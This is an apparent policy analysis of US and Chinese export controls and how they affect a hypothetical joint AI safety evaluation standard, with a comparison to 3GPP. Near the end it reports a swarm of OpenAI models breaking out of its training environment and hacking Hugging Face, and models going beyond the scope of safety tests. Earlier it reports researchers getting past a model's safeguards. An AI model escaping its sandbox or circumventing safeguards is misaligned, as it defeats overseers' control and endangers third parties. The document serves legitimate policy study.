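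Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

The effect on safety testing is probably modest, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a Chinese laboratory could run most evaluations on a small fraction of 760 chips. But a data centre close to the threshold has a reason to turn away even a small Chinese customer. The American exemption for standards work does not cover chips, so it would not help the laboratory.

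BIS used the same rule to remove a different control. In January 2025 it had created an export class, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce the wider rule containing this class, and in November 2026 it formally deleted the class and most of that rule. A month earlier, China had proposed a model control with the same 10^26 threshold.

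### What China proposes to control

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of additions to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft contains 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and to require a licence for the other 26.

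Among its AI items, the draft would ban the export of AI coding systems that autonomously write and alter malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on data that China classes as "core" to the state, and of high-performing agents built for defence, sensitive government work or critical infrastructure. Exporters would need a licence for other items, including methods for finding software vulnerabilities with AI and the designs of some advanced chips.

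The draft sets thresholds for large models, which 荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. A model's core technology needs a licence if the developer used at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but 荣 places it in the top ten.

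Since testers rank the same models differently, the ministries would have to decide whose top ten to use. The draft's thresholds for agents depend even more on the choice of test. One covers an agent that can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. An agent may meet that threshold when booking travel but not when writing software. Chinese export officials will therefore need an agreed evaluation method of their own, and a company that wants to avoid the licence will have reason to choose a test on which its agent does badly.

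Xinhua published the commerce ministry's explanation of what exporters could do under the draft. The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table below applies that explanation to restricted AI technology, not to prohibited items.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use its model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
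| Shares technology that is already open source or in a published paper | Outside the controls |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Does joint research using foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Takes part in writing an international standard | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

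Under the draft, for example, an American company may send questions to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 service, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model on the company's own machines. The exclusion for public technology doesn't apply because Baidu has not released ERNIE 5.0's weights. An American tester who wanted to examine the model without Baidu's filters would therefore need both Baidu's consent and a Chinese government licence. DeepSeek has already published V4 Pro's weights, so the draft doesn't affect anyone who downloads them.

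CAISI's tests of Chinese models have depended on published weights, and the draft leaves that route open. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The October draft is milder than a general restriction, but a developer would still need a licence to release a new restricted model, even if the ministry grants it automatically. Beijing could then slow the licensing process if it changed its mind about open weights.

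The draft seems aimed mainly at company sales. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Under the draft, similar companies would know in advance which technologies they may not freely take abroad. The ministry also cites safety, arguing that hostile groups could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure.

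### China's treatment of standards work

Unlike the US rules, the draft does not exempt standards work from its scope. Instead, the ministry promises an automatic licence, which it describes as close to "即报即出", meaning the export can go ahead as soon as the exporter declares it.

The Chinese automatic licence for standards work is harder to use than the American exemption but covers more technology. An American engineer who qualifies under section 734.10 needs no licence and files nothing, whereas a Chinese engineer would have to declare restricted technology first, which suits a prepared paper better than a live discussion. The American exemption covers only a few low-level classes, while the Chinese ministry's explanation sets no such limit on the restricted AI technologies that can get an automatic licence. A Chinese engineer could in principle bring a method for finding vulnerabilities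 with AI, which might be needed for a frank discussion of hacking tests.

The provision for standards probably does not cover AI that writes malicious code, because exporting that technology is prohibited and a company cannot get an automatic licence for prohibited technology. The American exemption similarly excludes tools for breaking encryption. Under both countries' rules, a group writing tests for hacking ability would have the least legal freedom where its tests most resemble real attacks.

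The ministry's explanation does not give safety testing itself equivalent treatment. A joint evaluation might qualify as joint research using foreign resources, or as standards work if it fed into an international standard. The ministry also promised more help with exports for technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. That would help an American laboratory only if the United States belonged to the organization, and American membership is hard to imagine given Kratsios's view of global governance. The ministry said China wanted to work with other countries on the dangers of AI technology spreading or escaping control, which is welcome but gives exporters no practical guidance.

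Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on China's draft list has had to register beforehand on the commerce ministry's online system. The ministry explained in a published Q&A that this requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and that it is meant to show the ministry what companies want to export and to prevent risks. The public consultation closed on 15 November. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, pointed out that registration applied immediately, even to exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The automatic licences won't be available until the final catalogue takes effect, so a Chinese delegate who wants to send restricted technology to a standards group today should probably register first.

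### Whether controls and talks affect each other

Bessent treats AI dialogue and competition as separate subjects. After Shenzhen he said that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview argued that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's ministry likewise said that its draft followed ordinary practice and targeted no particular country, and it made the announcement alongside its offer of dialogue on AI risks.

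Events in the autumn mostly support this view, and they show that a new control does not automatically end the talks. China published its draft three weeks after the Washington summit, and in November Bessent was still promising an exchange on testing. The leaders met in Shenzhen days after BIS issued its rule on remote access, and Xi talked about controlling AI risks on the day the rule took effect.

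There are still good reasons to expect a connection between the controls and the dialogue. After the May summit, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that Beijing wanted a stable relationship partly to forestall new American tariffs and export controls. If so, each new control gives China less reason to keep talking. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might retaliate for China's draft. After Shenzhen, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs on AI chips would be one of several tests of the détente.

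The trade truce already connects the AI dialogue to export controls. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its trade bargain with China, so at least one export control that matters to AI laboratories depends on the negotiations. Officials also discussed AI incidents during trade consultations in New York. They could therefore exchange a concession on one subject for a concession on the other, or withhold both.

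The autumn's events are a weak test of this risk because the AI talks had not yet required much of either side. Trump and Xi can agree that humans should control AI without sharing unpublished files. An exchange on testing would require officials, and probably developers, to explain methods they have reason to protect. A dispute over chips could make them unwilling to do so well before it made their presidents stop meeting. Huawei lost informal contact with Americans in 3GPP in much the same way.

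Even without the chip rule, though, the Shenzhen meeting might have produced the same general remarks and no text on evaluation, so it would be wrong to blame the controls. The governments had less than two months between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, the US government was wary of international rules for its own reasons, and neither government had publicly promised a document on testing by November.

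Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on testing there would more likely come from the two leaders' meeting than from the G20.

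## A joint evaluation standard taken through the rules item by item

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November could begin with documents that both governments have already published, but a shared standard would need more. Suppose an American evaluation institute in Boston and a Chinese research institute in Hangzhou decide to write a standard for testing whether an AI model can help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. A working group of thirty people, mostly from the two institutes, will draft it over eighteen months and post the finished text on the open web.

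Since 2022 the US exemption has depended on the activity rather than the type of organisation, so the group doesn't have to be a formal standards body. It must, however, be seriously working on a standard. In its 2024 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to protect "legitimate" standards work, and a group that swapped files for years without producing a draft would have a weak claim.

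### Nine things to send

Boston would start with a test method it has already published and a draft protocol for the new standard. The group would also need test questions, some public and some held out (kept secret), and elicitation code, which gives a model tools, instructions and repeated attempts to draw out its full ability.

Some test material is hazardous in itself, such as a working attack on software still in use or an expert's guide to marking answers about a dangerous pathogen. To agree on a threshold, the two sides would want to compare results, including those for unreleased models. Hangzhou might also ask for access to a closed American model, or for its weights.

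The table shows how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to each item for an unlisted institute and for one whose Entity List entry, like Zhipu's, covers everything subject to the EAR. The classifications are interpretations of the control list's wording, not BIS rulings. An exporter who wants certainty can ask BIS to classify a particular item.

| What Boston sends | Subject to the EAR, leaving the exemption aside? | Likely class | Does the standards exemption cover it? | Unlisted institute | Listed institute |
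|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | None | Not needed | No licence | No licence |
| Draft protocol | Yes | EAR99 | Yes | No licence | No licence |
| Public test questions | No | None | Not needed | No licence | No licence |
| Held-out test set without hazardous content | Yes | EAR99 | Probably | No licence | Probably no licence |
| General elicitation code | Yes | EAR99 | Yes | No licence | No licence |
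| Hazardous cyber or biological material | Yes | 4D004, 4E001 or 1E001 | No | Licence | Licence |
| Results for an unreleased model | Probably | EAR99, if they are technology at all | Yes, while they serve the standard | No licence | No licence while they serve the standard |
| Access to a closed model | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably no licence | Unsettled |
| Weights of a closed model | Yes | Probably EAR99 since November 2026 | Unsettled | No licence on paper | Unsettled |

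If Hangzhou is unlisted, six of the nine items can be sent without a licence, hazardous material needs one, and the last two depend on unsettled law. The count is the same for a listed institute, but only because of the exemption. Without it, only the published method and the public questions could clearly be sent without a licence.

### The six that pass

The public questions must meet BIS's definition of public. Anyone can download Cybench, a hacking benchmark that both American and Chinese testers have used, so it is outside the EAR no matter who receives it. Researchers who write biology questions often share them only with applicants they have vetted. A benchmark shared this way is unpublished, so Boston should treat it like the held-out set.

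The draft protocol describes general methods for testing software, which no control list entry seems to cover. An unlisted institute can therefore receive it under the ordinary rules for EAR99 technology, and a listed one can receive it because the group intends to publish the standard. These conclusions would not hold for an annex containing dangerous details, so the group should keep such details in a separate file from the start.

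Elicitation code needs the same care. A program that lets a model browse files, run commands and retry after a failure is general-purpose software, but an added module that assembles attacks and launches them at a target may fall into a controlled class. The same code library can easily hold both, so someone has to separate them before the partners exchange anything.

A bare score for an unreleased model is probably not technology, because if Boston tells Hangzhou that a model solved 12 of 41 tasks, nobody can build or operate anything with that information. Detailed results may be technology, because BIS counts prototype testing as part of developing a product. A transcript shows which prompts worked and where the model got stuck. It may also contain the attack code or laboratory advice the test was meant to elicit, in which case Boston would be sending Hangzhou hazardous material. Reading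 thousands of pages of transcripts before each exchange would be slow, but comparing transcripts is the best way to find out why two laboratories' scores differ.

For a listed institute, the need for a licence also depends on why the files are sent. Boston may send transcripts without one so that the group can decide where to set a threshold, and it may keep sending them after the standard is published, because applying a published standard is also exempt. If Hangzhou's engineers later ask for the most effective prompts to improve their own model, Boston would need a licence to give them the same files.

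### A public standard with secret questions

The held-out test set is the hardest of the six items because the exemption requires a standard that the group will publish, and the test questions have to stay secret.

Only the standard has to be public, though, not everything people release while writing it. Boston may therefore show harmless held-out questions to a listed Hangzhou institute to work out how testers should write, run and score such questions.

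That works only if the group drafts the standard carefully. If the standard defines a model as low-risk when it scores below 20% on "Set H", and only members may see Set H, the public can read the standard but can't apply it. BIS might reasonably conclude that an essential part of the standard is unpublished. The exchange would then resemble the private railway radio specification, which the exemption doesn't cover. BIS has given no guidance on a public standard with a secret annex.

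The group could try to solve this by offering Set H to anyone who joins and pays a fee, since BIS accepts that material shared with members on those terms can count as published. But model developers could then join and train on the questions, which would defeat the purpose of a held-out set.

A safer draft would instead publish instructions for building the test, covering the kinds of task, their range of difficulty, the tools and number of attempts a model gets, and how to score the answers. Each tester would then follow the instructions to write its own secret questions. Anyone could use the standard, so it would be genuinely published.

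The group would still have to show that two secret sets are about equally hard. Boston and Hangzhou could each write 100 hacking questions and run them on the same five open-weight models, which both can download. Both would also run one public set, and they would exchange only scores. Suppose the five models average 50% on the public set in both laboratories. That would suggest the laboratories run tests in much the same way. If the models average 46% on Boston's secret set and 71% on Hangzhou's, the gap probably comes from the questions. Hangzhou's may be easier, or some may have leaked into training data. The group could adjust the recipe and try again. Each side could also publish a hash of its set, a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

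This check is limited because two sets that match on open-weight models might not match on stronger closed ones, and neither side could spot a badly written question in the other's set. But it protects secrecy better than a lawful exchange would, because the exemption doesn't oblige a recipient to delete the questions or keep them from colleagues who train models. BAAI, for example, develops models as well as taking part in safety work, so a lawful transfer to it could still spoil the test.

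### Where the class still blocks the exchange

Publishing the standard doesn't help with the hazardous test material in the sixth row of the table. The publication exemption covers only certain classes of item, and this material usually belongs to other classes, which need a licence for China whether or not the institute is listed.

Two entries on the control list matter most for hacking tests. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which is broadly code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's instructions. Entry 4E001 includes technology for developing intrusion software. BIS controls both for national security reasons. A licence exception lets Americans send such items to many countries, but it mostly excludes China.

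Ordinary exercises should fall outside these entries. A task built on a flaw that the software's maker fixed years ago, and that security researchers have since explained publicly, uses published information. A program that finds new flaws and turns them into working attacks is much more likely to be controlled. Many cases in between are open to argument. Entry 4D004 is aimed at tools for producing and delivering intrusion software rather than at the intrusion software itself, so a single attack program used as an answer key might fall outside it, while a note explaining how to write the program might fall within 4E001.

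A note to entry 4E001 excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the entry. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. If a model finds a new flaw in a router during a joint test, 4E001 does not restrict Boston from telling the manufacturer.

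The exclusion would do little for the working group. Hangzhou isn't responsible for repairing the router, and the group has a reason to leave the flaw unrepaired because it wants to use it as a test question. The note also covers only technology, not the software in 4D004, and it doesn't cancel an Entity List entry. Warning a listed manufacturer could still require a licence, because the report would probably become EAR99 technology, which the manufacturer's entry also covers. If the flaw concerned a product built to a published standard, Boston could argue that the report helped to apply that standard, and the exemption might then cover it. That argument is an inference from two rules that BIS hasn't explained together.

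Biological material follows a similar pattern. Entry 1C351 of the control list covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, and entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. Only technology "required" for the controlled purpose counts, so general microbiology is not controlled, and neither is anything already in a textbook. An expert's unpublished notes on how to correct the mistakes of someone trying to produce a listed pathogen would probably be controlled. A good marking guide for a biology test can come close to that, since the marker has to know which mistakes matter.

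The published-information rule makes the result perverse. If Boston put a dangerous marking guide on the open web, the guide would generally no longer be subject to the EAR, and anyone, including Hangzhou, could download it. But Boston needs a licence to send the guide privately to five vetted scientists in Hangzhou. Export law therefore restricts the safer choice more, and only the evaluators' own judgement stops them from publishing the guide.

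The group has three practical ways around this block:

- Use stand-ins, such as a harmless microbe or a purpose-built piece of vulnerable software. These can go in the public standard or in an EAR99 set, but someone still has to check that skill on the stand-in predicts skill on the real thing.
- Keep hazardous questions at home. Each side writes its own and compares scores as described above.
- Apply for a licence for a fixed package of tasks, which BIS can inspect in advance.

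An unlisted institute would have a realistic chance with the third option if both governments supported the project, but a listed one such as BAAI would face a presumption of denial.

BIS can also move technology from one class to another. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the government might put AI models of concern into class 0Y521, a holding category for items the list doesn't yet name. The exemption doesn't cover that class, so if BIS put elicitation code there, the code could become controlled while the group was still drafting the standard.

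### Does access to a closed model count as an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software was not an export, provided that the user didn't receive the code or controlled technology. A tester in Hangzhou who sends prompts to a model on an American server receives its answers but not its weights. Under those opinions, Boston could arrange access for either institute without a licence.

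The US Commerce Department took a different position on 12 June 2026, when Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, public reports traced the order to a warning from another American company. Researchers had apparently found a way past the safeguards, exposing the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks for them.

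Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after it began.

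The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. It had sent such letters before, but Just Security, a site on national security law, called the breadth of this one "unprecedented" because export controls had not previously applied to access to the models.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the arguments over whether a model's answers "release" the model. Commerce's best argument is that access begins to look like a transfer if users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. BIS also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from its rule on releases to foreigners inside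 the United States, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of laborious copying shouldn't turn ordinary use of a model into a release.

The essay's argument is stronger. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, this suggests that BIS didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. But the letter shows that the department was willing to act on the broader reading, at least for a few weeks and against one company.

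BIS's November rule on renting chips doesn't settle the matter. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres and does not cover questions put to a chatbot.

A safety test raises a further problem because it is meant to produce dangerous answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual outputs might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop something the EAR control. The June letter didn't rely on this theory. If the theory is right, Boston could be making an export each time a model with its filters off gives a tester in Hangzhou a working attack, even though giving access to the model is not itself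 an export.

The exemption might help a listed institute if BIS treated access as a release. EAR99 technology that Boston releases to develop or apply a published standard is outside the EAR, and section 744.22, one of the letter's two legal grounds, applies only to items subject to the EAR. The other ground was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. BIS could use that power to give the model its own classification, which would take it out of the exemption. No court has considered any of this in a case about testing, so a cautious institute would ask BIS first.

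It would also need the developer's permission. Anthropic's policy bars companies with majority Chinese ownership, regardless of what BIS decides. The developer could avoid the question by running the agreed test itself and sending Hangzhou the score.

### Model weights after the January 2025 rule

Weights are easier to analyse than access, because handing over a file is plainly a transfer. The Harvard essay also treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. The classification of weights has changed.

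BIS created entry 4E091 in January 2025 and deleted it in November 2026. Under that entry, Boston would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to any institute in Hangzhou, and the standards exemption would not have removed that requirement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains that the control also covered some weights produced outside the United States. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

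No current entry seems to name the weights of a general-purpose language model, so they are probably EAR99. Read literally, the rules would let an American developer send the weights of its best closed model without a licence to an unlisted Chinese institute, or to a listed one if the release served a published standard.

That reading isn't safe to rely on for a listed institute. Testers can run almost any evaluation through a server, so BIS could argue that a developer that gave away the weights wasn't doing it for the standard. For any recipient, BIS could send the developer a letter like Anthropic's, and using section 744.22 this way would be less of a stretch for weights than for access. A closed developer is also unlikely to share its weights, since its business depends on keeping them. Open weights are public and outside the EAR, which is another reason to calibrate the two institutes'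 tests on open-weight models.

### Rules beyond the EAR

The exemption takes a release outside the EAR but has no effect on other laws, so Boston would have to check each file against several other sets of rules.

The State Department controls military technology through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Their control list includes biological agents modified to make them more effective as weapons, and the related technical data. The regulations exclude information in the public domain but have no equivalent of the BIS exemption for standards work. The department's policy is to deny licences for China, so a test that drew on unpublished research for a defence programme could not go to the Hangzhou institute, even if it were a private university with no military ties.

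Tests for nuclear risk would raise worse legal problems. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, and remains so unless the government declassifies it. The Energy Department separately controls American help to foreign civil nuclear programmes. The two institutes would be wise to leave nuclear risk out of their standard, although each could test for it domestically.

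The Justice Department's data-security rule, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts certain transactions that would give China, or people and companies linked to it, access to Americans' personal data in bulk. Human genomic data counts as bulk when it covers more than 100 Americans, and health data when it covers more than 10,000. The rule still applies if names are removed. Because it covers every organisation based in China, it applies to the Hangzhou institute whether or not BIS has listed it.

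Most test questions contain no personal data, and a virus's genome is not human data. The rule could matter if the group used patients' genomes in a biology task or shared records from a trial in which volunteers tried to solve laboratory problems with a model's help. Its main prohibitions concern sales, licences and similar commercial deals, so a free exchange between two research institutes might fall outside them, depending on their agreement. The simplest solution is to build the tests without such data.

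An American can also break the law through their conduct, even if every file is exempt. BIS forbids Americans to support anyone's biological or chemical weapons programme without a licence, even if the support involves only items outside the EAR. That shouldn't affect honest testing, but it is a reason for the Boston team to find out who in Hangzhou will use its biology material.

### The same list under China's draft

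Hangzhou would send the same nine kinds of thing to Boston. The next table applies China's October draft and the commerce ministry's explanation of it to these transfers, assuming the final catalogue keeps the same terms.

| What Hangzhou sends | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Published method | Outside the controls |
| Draft protocol | Probably outside, unless it describes a restricted technique |
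| Public test questions | Outside the controls |
| Held-out test set without hazardous content | Probably outside |
| General elicitation code | Outside, or an automatic licence if it meets a threshold for agents |
| Hazardous cyber or biological material | Prohibited for AI that writes malicious code; automatic licence for AI methods of finding vulnerabilities; unclear for biology |
| Results for an unreleased model | Probably outside |
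| Access to a closed model | Outside the controls if through an API, website or app |
| Weights of a closed model | Licence if the model meets a threshold; prohibited if the developer trained it on "core" state data |

Five of the nine items could probably go in both directions without a licence: the published method, the draft protocol, the public questions, the harmless held-out set and the results. The draft doesn't distinguish between American recipients, so it has no equivalent of the listed and unlisted columns.

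The Chinese draft is much clearer than American law on access, although Boston would have to test a closed model such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 with the developer's filters on.

Elicitation code is more likely to cause trouble on the Chinese side. 荣 lists thresholds for agents that go beyond planning. One covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reach 85% consistency. Another covers an agent that can use at least 200 outside tools and picks the right one 90% of the time. A simple test program would meet neither threshold, but one built to push a model to its limits on a long hacking task might use many agents and tools. The better that program worked, the more likely it is that Hangzhou would need a licence. The ministry promises automatic licences for standards work.

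The ministry promises an automatic licence for taking part in an international standard, but requires an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. If Hangzhou sent Boston the weights of a closed model so that the group could check its test method, the transfer could fit either description. The ministry also hasn't said whether a standard written by two institutes counts as "international" or must come from a body such as ISO. Taking the draft protocol to ISO's AI committee would help on this point, but it would slow the work.

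Biology tests are harder to classify. According to the Global Times, the draft adds five biomedical technologies, so a biology test may fall under a control unrelated to AI.

For software flaws, China already has a rule stricter than the draft. Since September 2021 it has forbidden security researchers to give details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product to foreign organisations or individuals, other than the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in a Chinese router during a joint hacking test, the Hangzhou partner could warn the manufacturer but couldn't give the details to its partner in Boston.

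## Whether model evaluation gives both sides the reasons that kept 3GPP together

The Boston and Hangzhou institutes could lawfully exchange most of what a joint standard needs, but they would also need a reason to do the work. Rival companies write mobile standards together because they expect to make money from the result. The table applies the three conditions for a joint AI standard (lawful exchange, continued attendance and use of the result) to six earlier cases.

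| Case | Was the exchange lawful? | Did both sides keep attending? | Did both sides use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in 3GPP | Mostly, though the law on informal talk was unclear until 2020 | Yes, with less informal contact | Yes |
| British inspection of Huawei's code | Yes, until the US chip rule of May 2020 put it in doubt | Yes | Partly: operators fixed flaws, but Britain banned new Huawei 5G equipment |
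| Chinese laboratories testing devices for the FCC | Yes | Yes, until the FCC began removing them | Until December 2028, when the FCC stops accepting Chinese reports |
| ISO's AI committee, SC 42 | Since 2022, for low-level technology | Yes | Doubtful: China writes its own versions |
| Zhipu and the Seoul commitments | Private exchange restricted since January 2025 | No regular meetings | No shared test to use |
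| American and Chinese tests of the other country's models | Yes, because each side works alone | They don't meet | No shared method |

Only 3GPP clearly meets all three conditions. It is also the case where companies on both sides had the most to lose by ignoring the result.

### What 3GPP was worth to its members

A phone maker that follows 3GPP's specifications can sell nearly the same handset in Shanghai, Lagos and Chicago. When the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan formed a telecom coalition, Light Reading's *6G fragmentation may have just gotten a little closer* warned that rival 6G standards would end the economies of scale that come from shared specifications and make equipment suppliers choose between versions.

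For 3G, China's largest operator, China Mobile, had to use a home-grown standard, TD-SCDMA, that hardly anyone abroad adopted. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, calls the company's later choice of the global 4G standard a "happier pick". The think tank believes China wants a single 6G standard so that Chinese firms can keep competing worldwide.

Members also earn royalties on their patented inventions included in a specification. Huawei charges 50 US cents for each consumer Wi-Fi 7 device, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026), so a company that sells 20 million Wi-Fi 7 routers a year would owe it $10 million. American companies have more at stake. Qualcomm's licensing unit brought in about $5.6 billion in fiscal 2024, roughly 14% of the company's sales but close to 30% of its profit, according to IEEE ComSoc's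 *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026). Qualcomm would have put part of that profit at risk if it had walked out of working groups to avoid Huawei.

Royalties explain less about why Huawei stayed in 3GPP. Its licensing income was about $630 million in 2024, or 0.5% of its turnover, and about $800 million in 2025. But a company with essential patents can also trade them for access to the patents it needs, and over the years Huawei had paid other companies nearly three times as much in royalties as it had collected. The market is also international. ICT Business' *Huawei to receive $630 Million Revenue from IP Deals* reports that about a third of the 2024 income came from the United States, where the government has shut out Huawei's network equipment.

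In October 2026 Huawei (2026) and Qualcomm announced a multi-year cross-licence, which lets each company use the other's patents. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents in computing, AI and networking if regulators approve, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The site calls it the first deal in which Qualcomm pays Huawei for patents, although the companies have not disclosed the price or who pays more overall. In 2020 Huawei paid Qualcomm $1.8 billion to settle overdue fees.

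Predictions about a split standard mostly come from people with an interest in avoiding one. Sisvel, a firm that licenses patents, predicts in *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting* that a split would reduce profit margins across the industry and perhaps delay 6G for a long time. Members' behaviour is better evidence. 3GPP's working groups met on 6G in Dalian, China, in May 2026, according to the wireless research company Ofinno, and a plenary is due in Boston from 7 to 10 December. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026) reports that operators want a single upgrade path from 5G.

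Governments could still split 3GPP, and MERICS warns that companies alone won't decide the outcome. But an American-led bloc would be short of factories. India, Vietnam, Taiwan, Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico have not signed the US telecom agency's call to action on 6G security, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026).

Patents also made it easier for companies to work openly. A company has to disclose an invention to patent it, so it loses little by posting a proposal on 3GPP's public server after filing.

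Commercial interest was not enough by itself. The Wi-Fi Alliance, whose members also sell worldwide, restricted Huawei within days of the 2019 listing, while 3GPP never did. Commercial interest gave companies a reason to look for a lawful way to keep working together, and 3GPP's practice of publishing its papers provided that way.

### What a shared AI test would be worth

AI models don't have to connect to each other the way phones and networks do. If the United States tests models by one method and China by another, both countries' models still work everywhere and no developer loses a sale.

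For AI, the closest equivalent to the global phone market is sales to other countries. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) that AI companies from both countries increasingly sell abroad. If foreign customers required a common test, American and Chinese developers would both save money by agreeing on one, just as equipment makers save money when one security report satisfies many mobile operators.

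But customers mainly pay for protection from harm to themselves. A bank in Jakarta wants to know whether a model will leak its clients' data, and has less reason to care whether the model could help someone abroad make a pathogen. Commercial demand would therefore support a joint test of reliability more readily than a joint test of dangerous abilities.

Test methods don't earn royalties either. A 3GPP member wants its own invention in the specification and wants everyone to follow it, whereas a model developer may prefer an easy test, or a danger threshold just above its latest score.

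Even American developers have struggled to arrange tests of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both companies are in San Francisco, so export controls don't keep them from testing each other's models, and both publicly favour cooperation on safety. One unfinished deal is weak evidence, and it shows some interest in mutual testing as well as an obstacle to it.

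The drawbacks of separate tests fall mostly on governments and the public, who can't compare the results. Developers have less reason than phone makers to pay for a common method.

American and Chinese AI developers have both had models act outside the limits set for them, a problem telecom companies did not have. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment in July and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also names Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among models that went beyond the intended scope of safety tests.

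Laboratories in both countries would benefit from better sandboxes, the sealed computer environments in which testers run models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings Institution event in October, suggested technical exchanges on sandboxes, loss of control, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The strongest self-interested reason for the two countries' testers to talk seems to be that each side can immediately use what it learns on its own models.

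Publishing evaluation work is harder than publishing telecom work because a test can teach people how to build what it measures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which helps a tester find the most the model can do but also improves its performance for any other user. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives a target to a developer who wants that ability. An inventor can charge a rival who learns from a telecom specification, but someone who publishes a hacking test earns nothing when a rival learns from it and may have helped an attacker.

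### Where researchers draw the line

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible joint projects by four risks. A project might advance the most capable AI systems in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or give a partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

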